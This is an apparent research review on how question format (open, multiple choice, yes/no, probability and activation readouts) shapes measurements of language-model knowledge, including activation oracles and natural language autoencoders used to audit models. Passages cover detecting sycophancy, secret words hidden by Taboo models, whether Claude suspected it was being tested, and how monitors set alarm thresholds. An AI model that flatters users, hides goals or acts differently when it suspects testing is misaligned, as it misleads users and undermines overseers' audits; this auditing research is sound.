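The audio benchmark allows a more direct comparison because Huang and colleagues posed 1,080 of its questions both with four options and as open questions. Language models graded each open answer against a checklist for that question. The team analysed five proprietary models and counted an open answer as a pass if it earned at least 80% of the credit and as a failure if it earned at most 20%. About 39% of answers fell in between, and the other 61% divide as follows.

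| | Open answer passes | Open answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right in multiple choice | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong in multiple choice | 6% | 15% |

When the models clearly failed the open-ended version of a question, they had still picked the right option 56% of the time (19 out of 34). Blind guessing would give 25%, and GPT-5.4 without audio scored 41% on the whole benchmark. If the failed questions had as many cues as the rest, luck and cues could explain about 14 of the 19 correct picks. In the other five or so, the models seem to have recognised an answer they couldn't produce.

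One question asked when the first customer testimonial begins in a ten-minute recording. All five models chose the right time, 08:12, from a list that also had 06:42, 08:24 and 09:10. Without the list, they answered 01:14, 04:55, 05:28, 08:31 and 08:44. Two of them quoted the sentence that opens the testimonial but put it at the wrong time. In every case, the listed time closest to the model's own answer was wrong, so the models were not just rounding a rough estimate to the nearest option. Perhaps being given a time let them check that moment in the recording.

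The gap depends on what the question is about. On questions that ask when something happens, open-ended scores were 53% of the multiple-choice scores. On counting questions, the models did badly in both formats, and having a list of numbers to choose from hardly helped.

In the 6% of cases that went the other way, the model produced the right answer when it wrote freely but was misled by the options. On one question that asked for a summary, all five models gave the right answer in their own words. With options, all five missed it, and four chose a more dramatic alternative. A wrong option can introduce an answer the model would never have come up with, and the model can then choose it because it sounds striking. Some of the 6% may instead be a grading effect, because an open answer can mention several things and pass if one of them is on the checklist, while a multiple-choice answer is limited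 to one option.

### Descriptions without a question

Even an open question contains a hint. Asking an oracle "What is the secret word?" tells it that there is a secret and that it is a word. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do without the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector *h* in place of a token and writes a short description *z*. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to predict the vector. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the prediction:

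loss = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The verbalizer earns more reward the closer the reconstructor's prediction is to the original activation. This reward doesn't require readable English, so the team first trained both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. On three Claude models, the reconstructor's predictions captured 60% to 80% of the variation between activations.

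The verbalizer's prompt asks for four or five snippets of text about the vector. It is the same every time and doesn't mention what the researchers suspect. This was useful when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine which question would have led them to those examples. If they had asked an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, a yes could have been a guess. When they reworded a question to oracles they had trained themselves, the oracles' scores moved by about ten points in either direction.

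The Taboo models provide a cleaner test. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), ready-made verbalizers described the activations of models that hid the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". On identical prompt text, the descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's at 2.8% at most. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used the verbalizer to describe the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's. This recovered the secret word for most of the models they tried.

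The format problem also arises when a judge reads the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave their judge three guesses at a secret word but had it choose from listed options when the target was, say, an author's native language. Torrielli and colleagues asked their judge a fixed yes/no question. On a set of attacks meant to extract an access code, the judge answered yes for 68% to 86% of positions. It also answered yes for models that nobody was attacking, because they had instructions to protect the code and their descriptions mentioned it.

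Open-ended answers also need thresholds. To find out whether Claude suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 positions per transcript and flagged the transcript if at least one description suggested that it did. If the grader were wrong about 1% of descriptions, independently of each other, this rule would flag 39% of transcripts in which Claude suspected nothing. The real error rate must be much lower, since the rule flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, but the team calls the rule arbitrary.

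A description can also be wrong, since the verbalizers often make up details, such as quotations that are not in the text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor identify the vector, which a false sentence can do as well as a true one. Some evidence counts against the strongest form of this objection. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the effect was noisy. And when the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description and added the resulting change in the vector to the model's activations, the model changed its planned rhyme about half the time. This shows a causal link between the description and the model's behaviour, but it can't confirm each claim.

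When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer of them, mainly by becoming vaguer, a common weakness of open answers. For example, it described a text about a Korean language programme at a university as an "academic event or presentation announcement". Bazzani and Mossing got better results by adding the penalty only for a short final phase.

The same work weakens the claim that only an unaided answer shows knowledge. Qwen3-8B judged an author's age group or native language, or a book's period, with each question worded 32 ways. For almost every wording, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The verbalizer that wrote the descriptions may have drawn some of these conclusions itself. Still, a model that answers badly may hold more information than its answer shows.

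### Room to reason

An open answer also lets a model work through a problem before it commits to an answer. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode switched off, on questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, presenting each question in three formats.

| | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.9% | 77.8% | 52.6% |
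| Wrote nothing but the answer | 62.5% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Showed explicit reasoning | 36.9% | 87.0% | 90.1% |

If half of the proposed answers in the yes/no version were right, the guessing correction lowers its score to 58%, not far above the open score. The multiple-choice score only falls to 70% with four options, and falls less with ten, so the list must have helped in some other way. Chandak and colleagues noticed in their own tests that models usually solve a problem first, then look for their result among the options, and try again if it isn't there. The list therefore probably helped by letting models detect mistakes, which they can't do this way with an open question.

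The last row complicates the view that open answers reveal what a model knows. With thinking switched off, the model still reasoned in nine out of ten open answers, so its score reflects what it can work out while answering as well as what it already knew. Lei and colleagues also forced four models to start their replies with the answer, and average accuracy fell from 84% to 33% on open questions, from 78% to 60% on multiple choice and from 84% to 75% on yes/no. Part of the difference between formats comes from the material, because the open questions in this test were all maths problems and most of the others were not.

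For a maths problem, it hardly matters whether the model already knew the answer or worked it out when asked, since most users are happy with either. It matters more when the question is about the model's own state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model asked afterwards whether it thought it was in a test can reread the conversation and use its clues to reach a conclusion it had not reached at the time. A fluent open-ended answer about a past state may therefore be a new inference rather than a report of that state.

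*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), a study of 27 models on 15 benchmarks, found that multiple choice remained a good guide to a model's performance in use as long as the model reasoned before it saw the options. An auditor might similarly be able to combine the two formats by recording an oracle's open answer before showing it the candidates.

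## The case that yes/no answers measure a threshold

An open question requires the model to produce an answer, and a list of options requires it to choose one. A yes/no question states a possible answer, so the model only has to decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. Researchers who use signal detection theory therefore argue that a yes/no score mixes the model's sensitivity with its criterion, the amount of evidence at which it switches from no to yes.

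On this view, a score on yes/no questions doesn't show whether a model has the relevant knowledge. A model may score low despite having good evidence because it says no to almost everything. It may also score high without that knowledge. If 95% of the replies in a test are honest, a model that always says no to "Is this reply dishonest?" is right 95% of the time without telling any two replies apart. The argument applies to any yes/no measurement, including tests of whether models can report injected concepts and verdicts from LLM judges that pass nearly everything.

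### One oracle, three scores

Suppose an activation oracle has to say whether a reply is sycophantic, meaning that it flatters the user or agrees too readily. For each reply the oracle computes some amount of evidence *x*. Assume that *x* follows a bell curve with a spread of 1 for both kinds of reply, and that the averages lie 1.35 apart, so d′ = 1.35. With zero at the midpoint, the averages are +0.675 and −0.675. If the oracle says yes whenever *x* exceeds *c*, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are

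H = Φ(0.675 − c)

F = Φ(−0.675 − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal numbers of both kinds, accuracy is ½(H + 1 − F).

| Test | Yes to sycophantic replies | Yes to other replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, c = 0 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Yes/no, c = 2.5 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 52% |
| Yes/no, c = −2.5 | 99.9% | 96.6% | 52% |
| Forced choice between two replies | – | – | 83% |

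The oracle has the same evidence in every row. At *c* = 2.5, it seems to know almost nothing, yet about 98% of its rare "yes" answers are correct. At *c* = −2.5, its overall accuracy is just as low, but an auditor who asked only about sycophantic replies would see a score of 99.9%.

In the forced-choice test, the oracle gets one reply of each kind and picks the one with more evidence, so the criterion plays no part. The difference in evidence between the two replies averages 1.35 and has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so the oracle is right with probability Φ(1.35/√2), or 83%. The rise from 75% to 83% comes from giving the oracle two replies to compare and has nothing to do with bias.

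An auditor can get the 83% without running a forced-choice test. The auditor records a graded score for each reply, such as the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and counts how often a sycophantic reply outscores another one. That share is the AUROC. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold slides from high to low. At threshold *t*, the curve's height is the share of true cases that score above *t*, and each small step to the right adds the false cases that score about *t*. The area is therefore

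AUROC = ∫ P(true case > t) · f(t) dt = P(true case > false case)

where *f* is the distribution of scores for false cases. This is the accuracy of a forced choice that uses the same scores. The result holds for evidence of any shape, as long as ties count as half.

### An oracle that said no by default

Bauer and colleagues found the same pattern in a real oracle, built on a Qwen model, that answered no by default. When they asked it whether a reply was sycophantic, its accuracy was 0.50, but the difference between its yes and no logits gave an AUROC of 0.83. If the evidence had equal spreads for sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, that AUROC would correspond to a d′ of 1.35, as in the example, and an unbiased threshold would have given 75% accuracy.

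Asking whether a reply was "somewhat sycophantic" instead of "sycophantic" could change accuracy by 20 percentage points, while the AUROC stayed fairly stable. In the worked example, moving *c* from 0 to 1.9 lowers accuracy from 75% to 55%, so accuracy can change that much without any change in what the oracle can distinguish.

The oracles' tendency to answer no by default explains some, but not all, of the poor results that Jakkli and colleagues reported. In their test with incomplete maths problems, the oracle reported missing information a little over half the time, whether or not anything was missing. Its d′ was therefore about zero, and an extreme threshold can't explain the failure. A high AUROC also doesn't rule out text inversion, since an oracle could reconstruct the text of the replies and use it to rank them by sycophancy.

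The sycophancy test is now part of AObench, an open collection of tests for activation oracles by Bauer and colleagues. Some of its tests have definite answers, such as the next number in a calculation, the option the target model would choose if someone interrupted its reasoning, or a secret word. Others check whether the oracle invents details, gives vague answers or gets the subject of the text wrong. These are harder to score, and the team has little confidence in its measure of vagueness. The team's new training methods modestly improved results on the benchmark as a whole. Giving an oracle several layers at once lowered its training loss but hardly improved its scores.

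The number of activations made more difference. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to reconsider, its average score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one token's activations to 2.10 with those of fifty tokens. More activations give the oracle more evidence, which changing a threshold cannot do.

The filter for secret words, which kept only the answers that most samples agreed on, also works as a threshold. The share of samples that agree is a graded score, so an auditor can treat an open answer the way signal detection theory treats a yes, as a response given when the score is high enough. Requiring more agreement produces fewer, more reliable answers without changing the oracle's knowledge.

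### Which way models lean

People tend to say yes to survey questions whatever their content. If language models had a consistent bias like this, researchers could measure it once and subtract it. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested this on 16 open models from four families. They used two sets of questions in which yes and no were correct equally often. One set asks about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other first gives a sentence of context, such as that Chao is making Yan's job easier, then asks whether Chao is helping Yan.

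Without example questions in the prompt, all four model families leaned towards yes on the general-knowledge set, and three leaned towards no on the other set. Adding two worked examples reversed the lean in some cases. Instruction-tuned models were less biased on average than their base versions.

Bhatt and Ivanova then tried two corrections. The first measured a model's preference for "yes" without a question and subtracted it from every answer. This often overcorrected, and in the worst case it reversed the average bias and left its size about the same. The second correction used part of the dataset to find the shift that makes the average log probabilities of "yes" and "no" equal, then applied that shift to the remaining questions. It removed between 91% and 106% of the average bias and raised accuracy by 1% to 7% of its previous level. So the threshold depends on the questions as well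 as the model. The second correction doesn't require the answer to any individual question, but it relies on half of the correct answers being yes.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports a more uniform pattern for five models on legal texts. The neutral questions named both options, such as "Valid" or "Void". When Braun instead asked "Is this clause valid?", English answers rejecting the first option rose by between 31% and 203%. Braun concludes that in English the models prefer the word "no", even where it signals agreement. The German and Polish answers showed no clear pattern.

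The evidence for a preference for the word "no" itself comes from questions of the form "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun compares the number of noes to these questions with the number of times the model chose "Void" in the neutral version. But a no here means that the clause is valid, so the comparison should be with "Valid". A simpler check is to count the noes across the "agree" and "disagree" questions together. A model that treats the two as opposites says no to exactly one of them for each text, so half of its answers are noes. Braun's counts for the 3,394 English texts give the following shares of noes.

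| Model | "No" when asked if it agrees | "No" when asked if it disagrees | Share of noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,978 | 734 | 40% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 837 | 1,605 | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2,105 | 269 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 51% |

By this count, four of the five models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. But the tendency to reject the statement rose in every English yes/no version. This may be partly an effect of the neutral version, which always listed the same option first.

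Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found strong leanings in both directions among 29 models. Their 14,320 questions test simple inferences with words like "probably" and "might". In one, the model reads that a guest will probably come to a party and must judge whether the guest might come. They also reversed the questions by asking whether the conclusion is false. Accuracy on the same question could differ by up to 64 points depending on whether it was negated with "incorrect" or "not correct".

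To stop a biased model from scoring well, Hasan and colleagues use a "competence floor", the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where yes is right and its accuracy on questions where no is right. Only 9 of the 29 models beat the 50% expected from random guessing. Under signal detection theory, these low floors may reflect biased thresholds rather than a lack of competence. The oracle in the worked example has a floor of 75% with an unbiased threshold, but its floor falls below 50% when *c* is more than 0.675 from the midpoint, and is only 3.4% at *c* = 2.5. A low floor is good evidence that a model's yes/no answers are unusable as they stand, but it can't show that the model is unable to tell valid inferences from invalid ones.

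### Separating stance, position, word and verdict

Bias is harder to measure on moral questions, because they have no agreed answers from which to compute hits and false alarms. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models whether they approved of a course of action, and separately whether they opposed it. The models too often gave the same answer to both, and the wording affected them far more than it affects people. But the repeated answer could have several causes, because a model that says yes is endorsing a statement, writing a particular word, and often picking the option that the prompt lists first.

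*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these causes by changing one at a time. The experiment covers ten models in 23 configurations, with 1.35 million trials on twenty dilemmas. Each dilemma is a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and following the rule.

The first step reverses the question by changing "approve" to "oppose". Let *p₊* be the probability that the model backs breaking the rule when "yes" means backing it, and *p₋* the probability when "no" means backing it. Then

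stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull = p₊ − p₋

A model that backs breaking the rule 70% of the time in the first version and 40% in the second has a stance of +0.10 and a pull of +0.30 towards yes. A model that always says no has a stance of 0 and a pull of −1.

The second step also reverses the order in which the prompt lists "yes" and "no". This splits the pull into two parts:

position = ½ (pull with yes first − pull with no first)

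word = ½ (pull with yes first + pull with no first)

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the pull was −0.91, the largest in the study, when "yes" was listed first. It consisted of −0.70 for the word "no" and −0.21 for the option listed last. When "no" was listed first, the two parts partly cancelled, leaving a pull of −0.49.

The word part could come from the word "yes" itself or from the affirmative verdict it expresses. The third step therefore replaces the words with letters, as in "A for yes or B for no". Huang independently reverses the verb, the meaning of the letters and the order of the options, which makes eight versions of each question. Averaging over them gives separate estimates of the stance, the preference for the letter A, the preference for the first option, and the preference for the affirmative verdict, whichever letter stands for it.

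The last step checks the stance without yes/no questions. The models rate how acceptable each course of action is, across varied numerical scales and wordings, and Huang takes the difference between the two average ratings.

Sonnet 4.5 had almost no preference for the affirmative verdict (+0.04), so its bias came from the word and the position. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Its bias in the ordinary yes/no test was only −0.08, but it preferred the affirmative verdict by +0.42 when it answered with letters, a preference that reversing the questions alone would have missed.

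This hidden preference may not affect Luna's ordinary yes/no answers. If it did, it should have shown up in the word part, because "yes" is always the affirmative verdict there, but that part was −0.03. Either a bias against the word "yes" cancels the preference, or the preference appears only when letters replace the words.

The result also depends on how the experimenter reverses the question. In a follow-up on three configurations, Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict, which had been between +0.38 and +0.42 depending on the labels, fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero in this test. A pull of −0.29 towards "no" appeared instead. For Sonnet 4.5, the pull towards "no" grew from −0.70 to −0.85. The method is good at showing that a bias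 exists, but the bias's size and type depend on both the model and the wording.

Easy questions can hide a bias too. Huang describes the probability of backing a course of action with the formula

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, *θ* is the stance from the ratings, *m* is the shift caused by the wording, and *s* sets how gradually the model switches. In signal detection terms, *m* acts as the criterion. Take *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.2. If the model is undecided (*θ* = 0), the two wordings give 82% and 18%. If it is firmly in favour (*θ* = 1), they give 99.8% and 97%. The wording shifts the threshold equally in both cases, but the shift changes the answer only when the evidence is close to balanced.

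When the models wrote their decisions in their own words, two LLM judges agreed that 97.5% of the answers took a side, and they never disagreed about which side. These stances had a typical correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. For these dilemmas, then, an open question avoids the biases of the yes/no format and still almost always gets an answer that takes a side.

### Can the threshold move by itself?

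If sensitivity and the criterion are separate properties of a model, a researcher should be able to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues tried this with questions about whether to use a tool. In one example, a room is very dry and the tool is a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture. A fixed rule calculates how much closer the tool brings the room to normal, on a scale from −3 to +3. The right answer is yes when this number is above zero. The same humidifier is the wrong choice for a dangerously wet room, so a model can't answer from its knowledge of the tool alone.

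For each of 44 open models, the team fitted a curve to the share of yes answers at each point on the scale. The steepness of the curve measures sensitivity, and the point where it crosses 50% measures the criterion. Of the 21 models whose criterion the team could measure well when they answered without reasoning, 18 said yes less often than the rule warranted. To check whether models were biased toward the word "no", the team asked 16 of them reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" A preference for "no" explained the caution of four models, while the other twelve remained cautious about acting. Size did not determine the sign of the criterion, since two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of zero.

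The team then took four models and added a vector to each one's activations that pushed it towards yes. They trained a copy of each model to imitate the altered model without the vector. On six other benchmarks, including two without yes/no answers, the copies became more willing to act in all 23 model-benchmark combinations that the team scored. On the five benchmarks where AUROC was available, it stayed within 0.02 of its original value. This is the strongest evidence that a language model's threshold is separable from its ability to tell cases apart.

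The same experiment shows that a better threshold helps little when sensitivity is low. Moving the criterion raised accuracy on new tool questions by one to five points, whereas training on the right answers raised it by 17 to 24. A model also does not seem to have one general threshold, since its criterion on the tool questions barely predicted its criterion on three of four other benchmarks.

Cacioli tested a simpler way to move the threshold: changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. The prediction was that raising the temperature would shift the criterion but not change sensitivity. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered trivia questions at seven temperatures, and Cacioli used the average log probability of each answer as the evidence that it was right. The criterion did shift, but the AUROC also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15 between the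 lowest and highest temperatures.

The models had not become more knowledgeable. The base version of Llama 3, for example, fell from 59% right answers to 34%. A higher temperature changes which answer the model writes, so the evidence changes along with the threshold. In experiments with people, by contrast, a researcher can reward yes answers without changing the picture or sound. Instructions also changed more than the threshold. A prompt asking for caution made the two instruction-tuned models refuse 8% to 11% of questions and lowered their sensitivity.

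The unequal spreads that Cacioli found limit what an auditor can learn from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Suppose the evidence for true cases is 1.67 times as spread out as the evidence for false ones, a ratio within the range Cacioli measured, and the AUROC is again 0.83. The usual formula then gives a d′ of 1.1 if the model answers yes to half of the false cases, and 2.4 if its threshold is as strict as in the 52% example. An auditor could mistake this gap in d′ for a difference in knowledge. The AUROC is the same in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer it when graded scores are available.

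### What an auditor still has to decide

Calculating AUROC requires known examples with and without the behavior being tested. For sycophancy, researchers can collect or write them. An auditor who suspects a hidden goal may not have any confirmed cases, and examples from a model trained to have such a goal may not resemble real cases. Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. With fifty examples of each kind, a measured AUROC of 0.83 is uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction.

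A monitor in use has to raise an alarm or stay silent, so someone must choose a threshold. Take the oracle with d′ = 1.35 and suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are sycophantic. With the unbiased threshold, it catches 75 of them and raises 2,475 false alarms, so only 3% of its alarms are right. With *c* = 2.5, it catches three or four and raises about seven false alarms, so about a third are right. To make the fewest errors overall, the threshold would have to be stricter still:

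c = ln(9,900 / 100) / d′ = 3.4

When the event is rare, the threshold that looked like a defect in a balanced test is closer to the best one, although an oracle that misses nearly every case is of little use as a monitor. An AUROC of 0.83 can overstate the oracle's usefulness because it averages over many thresholds that nobody would use for a rare event.

A few labelled cases from the real task help a lot. Dong and colleagues pushed five models towards acting on five benchmarks, and balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 model-benchmark combinations. It fell in only one when they used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the push. On benchmarks with answer words, adding a constant to the logit of one of them worked about as well.

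The threshold may still shift during use. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) gave 22 open models two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong wrote the first answer for the model, and switching only that answer between yes and no changed the model's log odds of saying yes to the second question, upwards for some pairs of questions and downwards for others. A monitor that asks an oracle several questions should therefore ask each one in a fresh conversation.

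Forced choice removes the need for a threshold but adds a bias towards one position. Suppose the oracle from the example treats the first reply as if it had 2 extra units of evidence. It is right 99% of the time when the sycophantic reply comes first and 32% when it comes second, so its average falls from 83% to 66%. An auditor who asks every question in both orders can recover the true sensitivity:

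d′ = (z(0.99) + z(0.32)) / √2 ≈ 1.35

An auditor can't test the options in only one order and then subtract a standard correction for position bias. In Huang's experiment, the Gemini models favoured the first option in the yes/no test, and the Claude models with a sizeable position bias favoured the last. The direction could change when letters or symbols replaced the words.

Forced choice and graded scores can also give different sensitivities, even though they are mathematically equal for the same evidence. Cacioli's instruction-tuned models picked the right answer from four options 95% to 98% of the time. Sensitivity calculated from these choices averaged 1.9 units higher than sensitivity calculated from the probabilities of the models' own answers. With scores so close to the maximum, the forced-choice estimate is imprecise. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since it is easier for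 a model to reject three wrong answers written by someone else than to notice a mistake in an answer it found probable itself.

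## The case for reading probabilities and activations directly

To answer a forced-choice question, a model has to understand the instructions, compare the options and produce the right letter. Every answer format adds tasks like these, and a model can fail at them even if it has the knowledge being tested. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure knowledge from the probabilities a model gives to ordinary text or from its activations. On this view, better questions can reduce the problem but never remove it. For similar reasons, researchers look for internal signals of injected concepts and of confidence.

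This approach is best suited to studying knowledge of language, because a language model assigns probabilities to words whenever it runs. A researcher can test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects without asking it any questions. For example, they can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word.

### Grammar with and without a question

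Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading probabilities directly with asking the model questions. They gave six models four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between two last words ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), judging one sentence, and picking the better of two sentences. For each task, they measured the probability of the text itself, then posed the task as a question worded three ways. They also used probabilities to score the answers to these questions, so the two methods differed only in whether there was a question.

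Measuring the probability of the text directly gave the best score in nearly every case. The results from direct measurement and from asking the model also agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. When asked, models did better at comparing two sentences than at judging whether a single sentence was good English. Signal detection theory would predict this, because a yes/no judgment needs a threshold. The direct method always compares two sentences, so some of its lead over the yes/no question comes from the comparison. Asking about both sentences together is a fairer test, and the direct method generally did better there too.

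Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir argues that this distinction doesn't apply to language models, because extra time or resources would not help them recover from an error. Hu and Levy suggest that it can apply if competence is taken to be the probabilities a model gives to text, and performance is how it responds to prompts. Their narrower, practical conclusion is that a model may have learned a rule of grammar even if it fails when asked about it.

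Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether a model's answers draw on its own probabilities at all. For a pair of sentences, they computed

Δdirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

and compared it with Δmeta, the model's log odds of choosing S₁ when asked, averaged over both orders. A model that could consult its own probabilities should give answers that match them better than they match another model's. But similar models have similar probabilities, so any model will match itself better than it matches a very different one. The real test is whether it matches itself better than a near twin. The 21 open models in the study, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, therefore included copies of the same model trained from different random starting points.

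A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model. Within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment asked which of two words continued a text better. The texts included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where shared knowledge of the right answer can't explain agreement between models. Again, there was no sign that models had special access to their own probabilities.

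Both methods were fairly accurate on grammar, but they often disagreed about which pairs were hard. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25. If each method were right on 85% of pairs, they would agree on 74.5% by chance, and a κ of 0.25 would mean they agreed on only 81%.

Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when Song and colleagues measured sentence probabilities directly, but larger models did better when asked. This counts against the view that sentence probabilities are the knowledge itself and questions only get in the way, because if that were true, asking should not help. A sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are and how plausible its content is, and perhaps large models can discount these factors when the question is about grammar. For such models, sentence probability is also an imperfect measurement and can't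 be the standard for judging the answers.

### Facts that models rank correctly but never write

For facts, *Inside-Out* measures how well a model can rank possible answers. Each question has a set of right answers, in different wordings, and a set of plausible wrong ones. Given a method *S* for scoring answers, the model's knowledge is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

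K = (number of pairs with S(right) > S(wrong)) / (number of pairs)

K is like an AUROC computed within a single question, except that ties count as failures. Comparing answers to the same question matters because a probe that labels answers one at a time could succeed by detecting that the model is unsure. A model can also know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

The team tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the right answer if it was missing, and had an LLM judge whether each answer was correct. They then scored the answers in four ways. The table shows Gemma-2-9B's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

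| Answer | Probability of writing it | Adjusted for length | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | .001 | .980 | .465 |
| Volvo (right) | .012 | .110 | .926 | .080 |
| BMW | .761 | .873 | .941 | .024 |
| BMW Group | .001 | .114 | .980 | .065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | .036 | .245 | .028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | .041 | ≈ 0 | .002 |
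| **K** | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe had the highest average K for all three models on all four kinds of fact. Its relative lead over the best other method averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never written it. Luck probably doesn't explain many of these cases, since a random ranking would put the right answer above fifty different wrong ones only 2% of the time. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the team added the right answer wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%, so the models lost more than eight points by failing to produce it.

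The study is good evidence that written answers understate what a model has stored, but the size of the gap is less certain. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible function of the output probabilities, and the study tried three. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, while the other methods were not, so some of its lead may come from that training.

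The results also don't support avoiding questions altogether. Of the three methods that used output probabilities, asking the model whether an answer was correct worked best in every case, so the added question evidently helped more than it hurt.

### Human or AI?

Laubrock studied how a model gets from its activations to its answer when it judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The study covers six base models, which are trained only to predict text, and the assistants their developers made from them through further training (post-training). The German texts were students' chat messages cut to 25 words, segments of local newspaper articles, and summaries of textbook chapters, each with AI-written counterparts.

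Laubrock read each judgment from the difference between the log probabilities of "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the options, so the models did not have to write anything. The table gives the sensitivity d′, which is zero for guessing and negative when the evidence points in the wrong direction.

| Texts | Probes, median | Answers of base models | Answers after post-training |
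|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The post-trained Qwen3-8B scored −1.01 on newspaper segments, so it leaned more towards "AI" for the human text in 76% of random pairs. In the chats, most of the post-trained models seem to have followed the wrong cues. They associated long words, nouns and adjectives with AI, but the students used more long words and adjectives than the AI did.

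Reading probabilities instead of written text didn't solve the problem here. The probabilities were still for answers to a question, and the information had already been lost or reversed by the time the model computed those probabilities.

Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d′ fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. The average decline was similar across three wordings of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 combinations showed a decline with all three. In the two models where Laubrock could best trace the decline, it appeared mostly during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example conversations. Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt improved most models' judgments but did not close the gap between base and post-trained versions.

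In 23 of 36 conditions, the criterion was so extreme that the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The criterion also sometimes depended on the order of the options. The OLMo 2 base model labeled 89% of the chat messages "AI" with one order and none with the other. Reversing the order moved the criterion by an average of 1.26 in base models and 0.30 in post-trained ones. Some of the post-trained models' apparent stability arises because the criterion can hardly move when a model gives nearly every text the same answer.

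Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. If this share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer who trusts the figure should raise the log odds of "AI" for every text by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

which multiplies the odds by 16. The base models moved by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six moved too far, by 3.67 to 10.93, and the largest shift multiplied the odds by about 56,000. The exception, OLMo 3 Think, hardly changed.

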